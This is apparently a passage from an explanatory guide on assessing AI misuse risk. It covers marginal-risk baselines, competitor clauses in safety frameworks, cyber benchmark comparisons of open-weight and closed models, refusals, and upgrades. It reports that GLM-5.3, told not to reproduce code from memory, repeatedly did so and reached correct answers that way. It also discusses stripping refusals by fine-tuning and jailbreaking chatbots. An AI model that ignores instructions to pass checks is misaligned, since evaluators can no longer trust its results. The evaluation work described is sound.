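A participant in the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes rather than the answers themselves, measures those outcomes over a longer time, and gives the system frequent feedback from the world. The danger also depends on how much of the world lies between the system's actions and the outcome. Training a system for years to raise a company's share price would be an extreme case. Current reasoning training also rewards outcomes, but over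 much shorter tasks.

### Scientist AI and the dispute over agentic designs

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes an alternative called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain a set of observations, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Developers would train the system to match the evidence, never to bring about a result. It could advise scientists. It could also estimate the harm from another system's proposed action, and software could block the action if the estimate was too high.

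*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the safety bet behind this proposal as "architectural", which is a little misleading because much of the difference lies in training. According to the paper, a language model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, but later training usually makes it so. Goal-directed and non-goal-directed systems could therefore have the same architecture.

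The 2026 paper offers a mathematical argument that this training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor could cause the kind of harm the paper considers only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be rare among the possible predictors, and nothing in the training would reward them. The result depends on assumptions about how training behaves. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation must achieve but don't provide a finished method, and their guarantee excludes misuse and honest mistakes.

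Ordinary software can turn a passive model into an agent. A program can prompt the model for what someone pursuing a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, feed the result back, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could do this deliberately or by accident, and propose using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous requests. One critic in the online discussion gives the example of a model that rates chess moves, which a user can turn into a chess player by always playing the highest-rated move.

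A defender of the proposal replies that an agent's outputs are dangerous because training selected them to bring about an outcome, perhaps despite people's attempts to prevent it. The defender argues that a truthful predictor, by contrast, gives the same answer whatever its users plan to do with it, and they can choose not to connect it to anything. Another participant suggests that a less agentic system might need more compute to reach the same ability, which could cancel some of the safety benefit.

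Non-agentic training is a good choice if the worry is that a system will pursue goals its developers never intended, but it offers little protection against a person with harmful goals who can write a loop that makes the model act as an agent. The label "non-agentic" is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe from misuse, particularly if anyone can download it. Evaluators should test such a model inside a capable scaffold before accepting that it is passive.

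None of these features appears in the announcement of the example model. If the company releases the parameters, users can add memory, tools and communicating copies themselves, so the evaluator should test the model with all three. Users can't easily make hidden reasoning readable, and the claimed new architecture is a reason to check for it early. The evaluator can give hard problems to the example model and to an ordinary transformer with similar scores, first with written working and then without it. If the example model's scores fall much less without written working, it probably does more of its reasoning without writing it down, and reading its chain of thought will be a weaker safeguard.

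## Choosing a baseline: what "no worse than a consumer chatbot" means

The choice of baseline often decides whether a model passes. If the company behind the example model says that it is "no worse than a consumer chatbot", the claim means little until the company names the chatbot and says whether the chatbot's safeguards were on during the comparison. Even then, matching the chatbot may not be good enough.

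### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, and marginal risk is the difference that one system makes to it:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk under the baseline

If a hospital has a 3 percent chance of a serious cyberattack this year, and releasing a model would raise it to 3.2 percent, the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. Someone deciding whether to release the model would look at the 0.2 points, while the hospital's security staff would care more about the 3.2 percent.

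*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several possible baselines. They include a person's performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. For an open-weight release, evaluators can also use the best model already free to download.

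An invented trial shows how much the choice matters. Novices try to break into a practice computer network, and 25 percent of those who use the example model succeed. Other groups use something else:

| Baseline | Novices who succeed | Difference made by the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 5% | +20 points |
| Search engine and a 2023 chatbot | 8% | +17 points |
| The company's previous model | 22% | +3 points |
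| Best open-weight model | 30% | −5 points |
| Competitor's consumer chatbot, as sold | 10% | +15 points |
| The same chatbot without safeguards | 45% | −20 points |

If the evaluator allows an increase of up to 5 points, the example model passes against three of these baselines and fails against the other three. A company that chooses its baseline after seeing the results can therefore usually find one that lets its model pass.

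Each baseline suits a different decision. Comparing a system with a search engine shows how much AI has helped attackers in total. Comparing it with the previous model shows whether an update made things worse, and comparing it with the best open-weight model shows whether a new downloadable model would give attackers anything they lack. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to identify minimal and substantial increases in risk by comparison with appropriate base cases. That is sensible, but people will disagree about which base cases are appropriate.

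### Before AI or after it

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies do not consistently specify which type they use.

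Amazon's critical threshold for cyberattacks requires a material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). If "tools" includes chatbots, the baseline rises whenever another company releases a better one. A model that exceeded the threshold in January could then be below it by June, even if nobody changed the model. Microsoft's policy is clearer because it mentions currently available open-weight models.

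A pre-AI baseline stays the same, so evaluators can use it to track how far risk has risen, but it describes a world that no longer exists. A new model could look very dangerous compared with a search engine even if everyone could already download something better, and withholding it would then protect almost nobody. A post-AI baseline avoids this mistake but can hide a large total increase in risk. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers specify which type they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

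### A chatbot is a model plus its safeguards

In the invented trial, the consumer chatbot's underlying model is much better at hacking than the example model. But suppose its safeguards stop seven out of eight novices, who then have only a search engine. The share who succeed is

1/8 × 45% + 7/8 × 5% = 10%

The example model is therefore the smaller hazard. But if its maker releases the parameters and anyone can remove its refusals, it is the larger risk, because 25 percent of novices succeed with it.

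Leading chatbots are an especially awkward baseline because their makers consider some of the underlying models dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its safety policy. Jackson and colleagues report that a model reaches this level if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

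OpenAI's public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. If another company matched Astra's abilities and released its model's parameters, it could truthfully say that the model was no more capable than one already on the market, even though the release would give attackers a Critical-level model without the refusals.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a model its developer controls. They also argue that evaluators should judge it by what a well-resourced attacker could get from it after fine-tuning. Most users don't need to know how to fine-tune a model themselves, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered version.

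The chatbot's safeguards don't work equally well against everyone. A skilled attacker may know a jailbreak that novices don't, so the chatbot's success rate for that attacker is closer to 45 percent than to 10. The example model could then be less helpful than the chatbot to skilled attackers but much more helpful to novices. An evaluator should report the two groups separately, since an average could hide both effects.

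Safeguards also vary between versions of a chatbot. According to the glossary of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a model can have many versions with different tools and safeguards, and a comparison between models refers to a single version of each. The company in the example should therefore name the version it used and the date of the test. It should compare its model with the chatbot as sold and, if the chatbot's maker cooperates, with the same chatbot without its safeguards.

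### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

AI companies' safety frameworks set out what protections a model needs once it becomes capable of serious harm. Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with such frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with fewer safeguards.

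OpenAI's framework allows this only if OpenAI rigorously confirms that the other model has reached a high level of capability without comparable safeguards, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, since rewritten, allowed a similar adjustment on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Anthropic promised that if it made such an adjustment, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation.

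Meta's framework used a more demanding test, under which a model was critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, the test has the strange result that if two companies release equally capable models, neither is critical, because the scenario could occur with the other one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

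This kind of reasoning has been compared to a legal problem about asbestos. A worker works at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, even though no single owner could have prevented the illness.

The companies' main argument is still reasonable. If attackers can easily use an unprotected model, strong safeguards on an equally capable one may achieve little and have serious drawbacks. But Williams and colleagues point out that weakening those safeguards would leave misuse unchanged only if attackers knew about the unprotected model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both. They doubt that all three conditions hold. An attacker may simply use the most famous chatbot, in which case weakening its safeguards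 helps that attacker even if a less famous, unprotected model was already available.

Accidents are harder to excuse in this way because their number depends on how many people use a model. If one chatbot gives dangerous health advice to one user in a million, a second chatbot with the same error rate and an equal number of new users doubles the harm. The risk of losing control of a system can also add up. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 percent.

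A company would also have to know a lot about its competitor's model. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and their published test results may not be comparable. Even assessing one's own model is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. Commercial pressure would make it hard for a company to resolve such doubts about a competitor's model impartially.

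Competitor clauses also let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, and every company is at 8 until one releases a capable model at 2. The others could all drop to 3 and still be more protective than that company. OpenAI's condition would keep it from dropping to 2, but would still let it give up most of its protection.

European transport regulators use comparisons differently. Under a principle known by its French abbreviation, GAMAB, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Both this rule and a competitor clause measure risk against something that already exists, but the transport rule refers to good current practice, while a competitor clause applies when somebody else's practice is bad.

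*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. It scored 12 frameworks, and every company got less than 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a defined limit, an outsider struggles to tell when a series of reasonable-looking adjustments has gone too far.

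### How small increases accumulate

A rule that compares each model with the previous one can permit a large increase in total. Suppose a company may release a model if it is at most 5 percent riskier than the last. If it uses the full allowance every time, the risk after twenty releases is

1.05^20 ≈ 2.65

times the original level. The risk doubles by the fifteenth release. A company that released a model every two months would reach 2.65 times in a little over three years, although no single release had raised the risk by more than 5 percent. The same rule would have prevented it from making the whole change at once.

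A comparison with the original model would stop this increase early, because the second release would already be 10.25 percent riskier than the original. The company could also set a cumulative limit. If it allowed a total increase of 50 percent, it could make eight releases, each 5 percent riskier than the last, before it had to reduce the risk or stop.

Small increases are also hard to detect. Suppose 20 percent of novices succeed at a task with the old model and 21 percent with the new one, a relative increase of 5 percent. An evaluator would need about 25,000 novices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Human trials are rarely close to that size. But if the success rate eventually rose from 20 to 53 percent, about 30 people per group would be enough. A series of trials comparing each model with the previous one could therefore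 find "no significant difference" every time, while a small trial against the original model would probably reveal a large one.

Several developers can produce the same effect together if each treats the latest model from any company as its baseline. The twenty releases could then come from different companies, and the total could rise much faster. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

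The 5 percent figure is only an illustration, and risk doesn't have to rise with every release. For example, defenders can use better models to repair software. Tse and colleagues argue that how much capability is acceptable depends partly on how well a society can withstand and recover from attacks. If defences improve by 5 percent for every 5 percent increase in attackers' abilities, total risk could stay about the same. Developers who rely on better defences to offset risk should measure the improvement, since defences may not improve as fast as new models are released.

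### The EU's "similarly safe or safer models"

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act, contains a formal version of "no worse than". An appendix, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model" for a particular systemic risk, such as cyberattacks.

A reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have a developer that has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable, and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer making the comparison must also know enough about the reference model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

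The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could be expected to increase the risk materially.

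This is a much better test than comparing scores alone, because it includes safeguards. A model that matched a chatbot's abilities but lacked its refusals would fail if the missing refusals materially increased the risk. The Code also requires a wide safety margin when the developer is uncertain about the reference model.

A company would have trouble using a competitor's chatbot as its reference. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, and about other models for which it has all the necessary information, including the parameters. A company that has only used the public chatbot would have to show in some other way that it knows enough about the model.

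For any risk on which a model meets the test, the developer doesn't need independent external evaluators before release and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for the relevant risks, the developer also doesn't need to publish a summary of its safety report.

The Code only partly solves the accumulation problem. It lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk, and a fully assessed model can become the reference for the next one. A developer could therefore update the reference with each release, and the appendix doesn't require a comparison with the original. However, the developer must still decide whether each model's risks are acceptable under the criteria in its own framework. These criteria limit the total increase if they are strict and stay fixed, but vague criteria could let the reference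 move far from the original.

The Code uses a different comparison for security. Developers don't have to meet its requirements for protecting parameters from theft if their model is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This exemption makes sense when a thief could download something better for free. But a model that is worse in general could still be unusually good at one dangerous task, so developers should compare the specific abilities a thief might want.

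### Whether marginal risk is a sound basis for decisions

The best argument for marginal risk is that it isolates what a decision changes. If attackers can already do something easily with existing tools, refusing to release another model that does the same deprives ordinary users of its benefits without making anyone much safer. Tse and colleagues accept this argument for open-weight models, but say most current evaluations don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

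Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Williams and colleagues explain that absolute risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. A simple model of expected harm shows why a comparison helps:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Nobody knows how many people will attempt a serious attack or how much damage one would do. But if those two numbers are the same with and without the new system, an evaluator can still compare the expected harms, because they cancel out in the ratio. In the invented trial, the example model makes success five times as likely as a search engine alone does, so expected harm is also five times as high. The number of attempts no longer cancels out if the model encourages more people to try. If it doubled the attempts, expected harm would be ten times as high as with a search engine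 alone.

The same approach is useful outside security. Organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system often can't check whether either one gives correct answers, because outcomes arrive late, are too expensive to verify or can't be known. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore offers a framework for assessing the marginal risk instead. It also notes that people often consider long-standing systems safe by convention. A popular chatbot could gain the same undeserved trust, and every model that matched it would then be trusted too.

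A laboratory with a 1 percent monthly chance of leaking a dangerous virus doesn't become acceptable because another laboratory is equally careless. Some critics therefore reject marginal risk as an excuse for recklessness, but a correct calculation of marginal risk leads to the same conclusion about the laboratory. The second laboratory raises the monthly chance of a leak from 1 percent to 1.99 percent, adding almost as much risk as the first.

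The objection is much stronger when the total risk is already high. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 50 percent chance of causing the same irreversible disaster. The total risk is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. If any one company withdrew, the total would still be 75 percent, so each company can say it adds only 12.5 percentage points. Those contributions add up to only 37.5 points, so more than half of the total risk would appear to be nobody's responsibility.

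Critics also complain that companies treat their competitors' behaviour as fixed when they could try to change it together. A company deciding alone may have to take other models as given. A regulator can restrict all of the companies at once, so its baseline should be the risk if none of them released such a model. Companies negotiating a common standard should use the same baseline. Marginal risk is a good way to compare one decision-maker's options, but someone still has to decide how much total risk is acceptable.

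For the example model, an evaluator should not accept "no worse than a consumer chatbot" as a sufficient answer. If the company keeps the parameters on its servers, the evaluator should compare the company's whole product with the chatbot as sold, with both sets of safeguards in place. If the company plans to release the parameters, the more relevant baseline is the best open-weight model already available, with refusals removed from both models. The evaluator should also record the difference from a search engine alone, and use the search engine as a baseline again when the company announces its next model.

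## Testing a system against consumer chatbots

Once the company behind the example model has named a chatbot and a version, an evaluator can compare the two systems. The cheapest test is a benchmark of short tasks. Simulated attacks with many steps cost more. Trials with people cost the most, but only they measure uplift directly.

GLM-5.3 is a good test case for these methods because several organisations have compared its hacking ability with that of closed models. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model in August 2026. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, has 750 billion parameters, according to *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), a report by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Z.ai states in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that both versions use the same base model and that every improvement came from post-training.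 An evaluator who looked only at size and pre-training compute could not have told the two models apart.

### Short tasks

A benchmark gives every system the same questions and marks the answers in the same way. A careful evaluator also fixes the number of attempts and the tokens available for each. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Some tasks needed only a general technical background, while eight would normally need someone with more than ten years in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty, so its overall score did not come from the easy tasks alone.

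Anthropic tested how well GLM-5.3 could write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given to trusted defenders in April instead of releasing it to the public. Mythos Preview was a demanding comparison. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic's main worry was that the model could turn flaws into working components and then combine them into complete attacks.

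Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports results from ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web pages' code. In 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits (12.2 percent) and Mythos Preview produced 56 (13.7 percent). If the attempts were independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 points in Mythos Preview's, so the test doesn't show that either model is better. The interval would be wider if many of the attempts targeted the same flaws.

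Anthropic's second, harder test required a model to take full control of what a program does next. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 solved 4 percent of the test's 100 randomly selected tasks and Mythos Preview solved 6 percent. GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved none.

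A score of zero in 100 attempts doesn't prove that a model can't do the tasks, since a model with a 3 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail all 100 about one time in twenty. GLM-5.3's lead over the models with no successes could also be due to chance. If two equally good models solved four tasks between them, one of them would have solved all four about one time in eight. The test is also too hard to rank weaker models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), working with AISI, found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on easier cyber tests, but both scored zero here.

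Anthropic's results put GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, close to Mythos Preview and probably ahead of Opus 4.6, an ordinary commercial model from six months earlier. Mythos Preview was not a consumer chatbot, because Anthropic had withheld it from the public. An evaluator who compared GLM-5.3 only with Mythos Preview could truthfully report "no significant difference" and make it sound reassuring.

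### Simulated attacks with many steps

Short tasks can't show whether a model can combine its skills. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 was technically strong on short, separate tasks but completed none of CyScenarioBench's multi-stage attacks. It often finished the early stages but failed to carry that progress into the later ones. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had comparable technical skill but did better on the multi-stage attacks.

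Small differences in reliability have large effects over a long attack. If a model has a 98 percent chance of completing each of 32 steps and can't retry, it finishes all 32 about 52 percent of the time. A model with a 95 percent chance per step finishes about 19 percent of the time. On a benchmark of single steps, the two models would score only three points apart.

One of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Every model starts from the same point, with a limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI runs each one ten times. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, reaching about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

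In October 2026, Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios drawn from real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In those three, it moved from one compromised application to services inside the network, coordinated its work across several machines, and repaired its own scripts when they failed. Two months earlier, Kimi K3 had become the first open-weight model to complete a scenario, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

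The leading closed models were well ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and Realtid reports a score of twelve out of twelve for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The tests were not identical, so these results indicate that GLM-5.3 was behind, but not exactly how far.

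Simulations also leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult. AISI's networks have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalls, the evaluator may not know whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. This makes it harder to predict what an upgrade would do, because a better scaffold might fix a planning problem without adding hacking skills.

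### How many months open-weight models lag

Evaluators often turn such results into a lag, by finding the closed model that performed about as well and comparing release dates. Estimates for hacking ability in 2026 are fairly consistent:

| Open-weight model | Source of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
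| GLM-5.2 | CAISI (2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | US standards institute, reported by The Straits Times | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The last estimate is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The institute in the row above it is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI. The lag depends on the skill compared. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to a model released in February 2026, but its general ability to one released in December 2025. AISI's short tasks and simulated attacks also give different lags for the same model, although AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

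AISI found that open-weight models lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July 2026. It cautioned that the narrowing did not show whether open-weight models would soon match the large jumps it had seen from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, about four months after Anthropic announced that model. Irregular's results suggest a larger gap for long attacks.

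Defenders can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate how long they have before a hacking ability in today's best closed models becomes available without a company controlling its use. Like the lags for models on gaming cards, this lag describes only the best open-weight models. It is also counted from the closed model's release or announcement, and the company may have had the model for months by then.

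### Trials with people

To measure uplift, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give every group the same task, time and equipment, and vary only the tools. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in success probably comes from the tools. None of the automated tests can measure uplift, because a model that performs well on its own may still give advice that a novice can't follow.

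Hong and colleagues (February 2026) ran a trial of this kind in a biology laboratory with 153 novices. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other had only the internet. The novices attempted a series of practical tasks that together represented the work needed to make a virus. In the group with language models, 5.2 percent completed the core series, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

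These percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people with language models and 5 of 76 without. One more success in the language-model group and one fewer in the other would have reversed the order. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 points worse with language models to 6 points better, and a gain of 6 points would have almost doubled the success rate. For the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit, language models would have needed to raise success from 6.6 to about 22 percent. The result is good evidence against a very large effect on completing the whole series, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

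The researchers also pooled the individual tasks, which gave them more successes to analyze. They estimated that language models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no effect (1.0) and a doubling. Because the researchers did this analysis after seeing the main result, it is better treated as a reason to run a larger trial than as a finding.

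The models also date from mid-2025. Human trials take months, so developers will usually have released better models before the results appear. A null result for 2025 models can't show that 2026 models provide no uplift, and a trial with novices can't show how much a trained biologist would gain. Hong and colleagues compared language models with the internet, so their trial doesn't show whether a new system would help more than an existing chatbot. Testing that would require a third group using the new system.

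Anthropic's work with expert users has the opposite weakness. According to Kumari, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computation, at a cost of $20.40. This is strong evidence that an expert can do the work cheaply, but it doesn't measure uplift, because no similar expert attempted the same job without the model or with a consumer chatbot.

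### Refusals mistaken for inability

Most benchmarks give no points for a refusal. If a chatbot can solve 80 percent of the tasks in a hacking test but refuses half of them at random, it scores 40 percent. An open-weight model that attempts every task and solves 50 percent gets a higher score, even though it is much less capable at hacking.

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, could not finish one of its tests on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused. If SaferAI had scored the missing result as zero, a very capable model would have appeared harmless. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks, so refusals did not lower its score.

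Refusals still matter to people who use the product. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. A less capable model was more useful for that job. Evaluators should therefore count refusals, failed attempts and successes separately. The share of successes among all tasks describes the product as sold, while the share among attempted tasks is a rough guide to the underlying ability, because models may refuse the most dangerous tasks, which are often also the hardest.

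### Unequal scaffolds and budgets

A comparison between two models is often a comparison between two sets of tools. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes how Semgrep, a software-security company, tested AI systems on finding a common flaw that lets users see other people's data. The score combines the share of real flaws a system finds with the share of its reports that are correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent. Claude scored 37 percent in one configuration of Anthropic's coding software and 28 percent in another. Claude's score thus changed by 9 points with the configuration, while GLM-5.2 beat Claude's better score by only 2 points. Semgrep's own specialised system scored 53 to 61 percent.

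Using the same scaffold for every model makes a test more consistent, but that scaffold may suit some models better than others. Letting each developer choose its own scaffold gets closer to each model's best performance, but it favors developers who put more work into their scaffolds. An evaluator can run both comparisons. If the ranking changes, the difference between the models is probably smaller than the effect of the scaffolds. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

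Budgets raise a similar problem, because AISI gave every model the same number of tokens even though token prices differ widely between companies. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra runs would help less if the model kept stalling at the same step, but comparing models at equal cost could still give quite different results from comparing them at equal tokens, and attackers are more likely to be limited by money than by tokens.

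### Recalled answers

A model can pass a test because its training data contained the answer. Researchers at Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs they examined, the model drew on code it had reconstructed from memory. Help Net Security explains that the recalled code sometimes provided an early clue and sometimes only supported a finding the model had already made, so these successes can't all be dismissed as copying.

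Recall is particularly misleading in tests with planted flaws. A model that has memorised the original program can look for what has changed. An attacker searching for an undiscovered flaw has no clean copy to compare, because the flaw is in the published version. The model's score on planted flaws would therefore overstate how well it finds real ones. Disconnecting the model from the internet doesn't prevent this, because the original code is already in its parameters.

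In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers that way, so an evaluator who checked only the answers would have missed the violation.

Irregular has seen closed models use recalled code too, so the effect may partly cancel out when an evaluator compares two systems. It cancels fully only if both have memorised the same material equally well. Private code written after both models finished training is a better test. If that isn't available, the evaluator can rewrite familiar programs so they look different but work the same way, and check how far each model's score falls.

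### Different tasks and different scoring

Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 show how much a ranking can depend on the task. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, scored 83.8 percent, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Mythos 5 did much better on two tests of turning flaws into attacks. It led by 78.0 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, and it completed 247 tasks to GLM-5.3's 130 on ExploitGym, a six-hour test.

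Scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from different tests. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's results and 12 percent in Anthropic's, a difference too large to be chance. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, so Z.ai probably gave credit for partial progress, though budgets or scaffolds could also have differed. Comparing Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's 14 percent for Mythos Preview would make GLM-5.3 look almost four times as good, even though Mythos Preview narrowly beat it in Anthropic's test.

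Irregular's scenario results need similar care. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios it attempted, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13. If Astra's ten were all among GLM-5.3's 13, Astra would still lead by nine to three even if it would have failed the others. The gap might disappear if the ten were different and much easier. The comparison is also fair only if both models had the same number of attempts at each scenario, because a single success counts as completing it.

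The best remedy is to run both systems again on the same tasks in the same week. Evaluators can always rerun an open-weight model, because its parameters don't change. But a company may alter or withdraw its chatbot, so evaluators should keep complete records of the earlier test, including the model's written reasoning.

The evaluator should first give the example model and the chosen chatbot short hacking tasks under the same conditions, then repeat the comparison at equal cost. If the example model comes close to the chatbot, both should attempt the simulated attacks. Ten failed runs would not rule out a dangerous ability, since a model with a 26 percent chance of success on each run would fail all ten about one time in twenty. A human trial would need about 100 novices in each group to reliably distinguish the invented success rates of 10 percent for the chatbot as sold and 25 percent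 for the example model. A government institute could afford this trial, but it would probably not finish before the company's planned release, so the decision would have to rest mainly on the automated tests.

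## How upgrades can make a modest model dangerous

Those automated tests measure the example model only in its current form, and upgrading it could cost a tiny fraction of what the company spent on training. The evaluator therefore has to estimate how much the people likely to have the model could improve it.

### Reachable capability

Besides contextual and reachable capabilities, Sharkey and colleagues define a system's absolute capabilities as everything it could do with any imaginable tools and access. A model that sits unused on a disk has the absolute capability to act as a chatbot, even though it can currently do nothing. Connecting a model to the internet lets it use more of its absolute capabilities, while retraining changes what those capabilities are.

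One definition of reachable capabilities leaves out retraining, so an evaluator needs the broader sense of the term, which includes any upgrade that someone has the money, skill and time to make. In this sense, the same model has a lower reachable capability for a teenager with a gaming computer than for an intelligence agency.

### Measuring an upgrade in training compute

Upgrades are hard to compare because researchers measure them on different tests, and ten extra points in mathematics may be harder to get than ten extra points in general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

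1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the upgrade and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the upgrade would need to get the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

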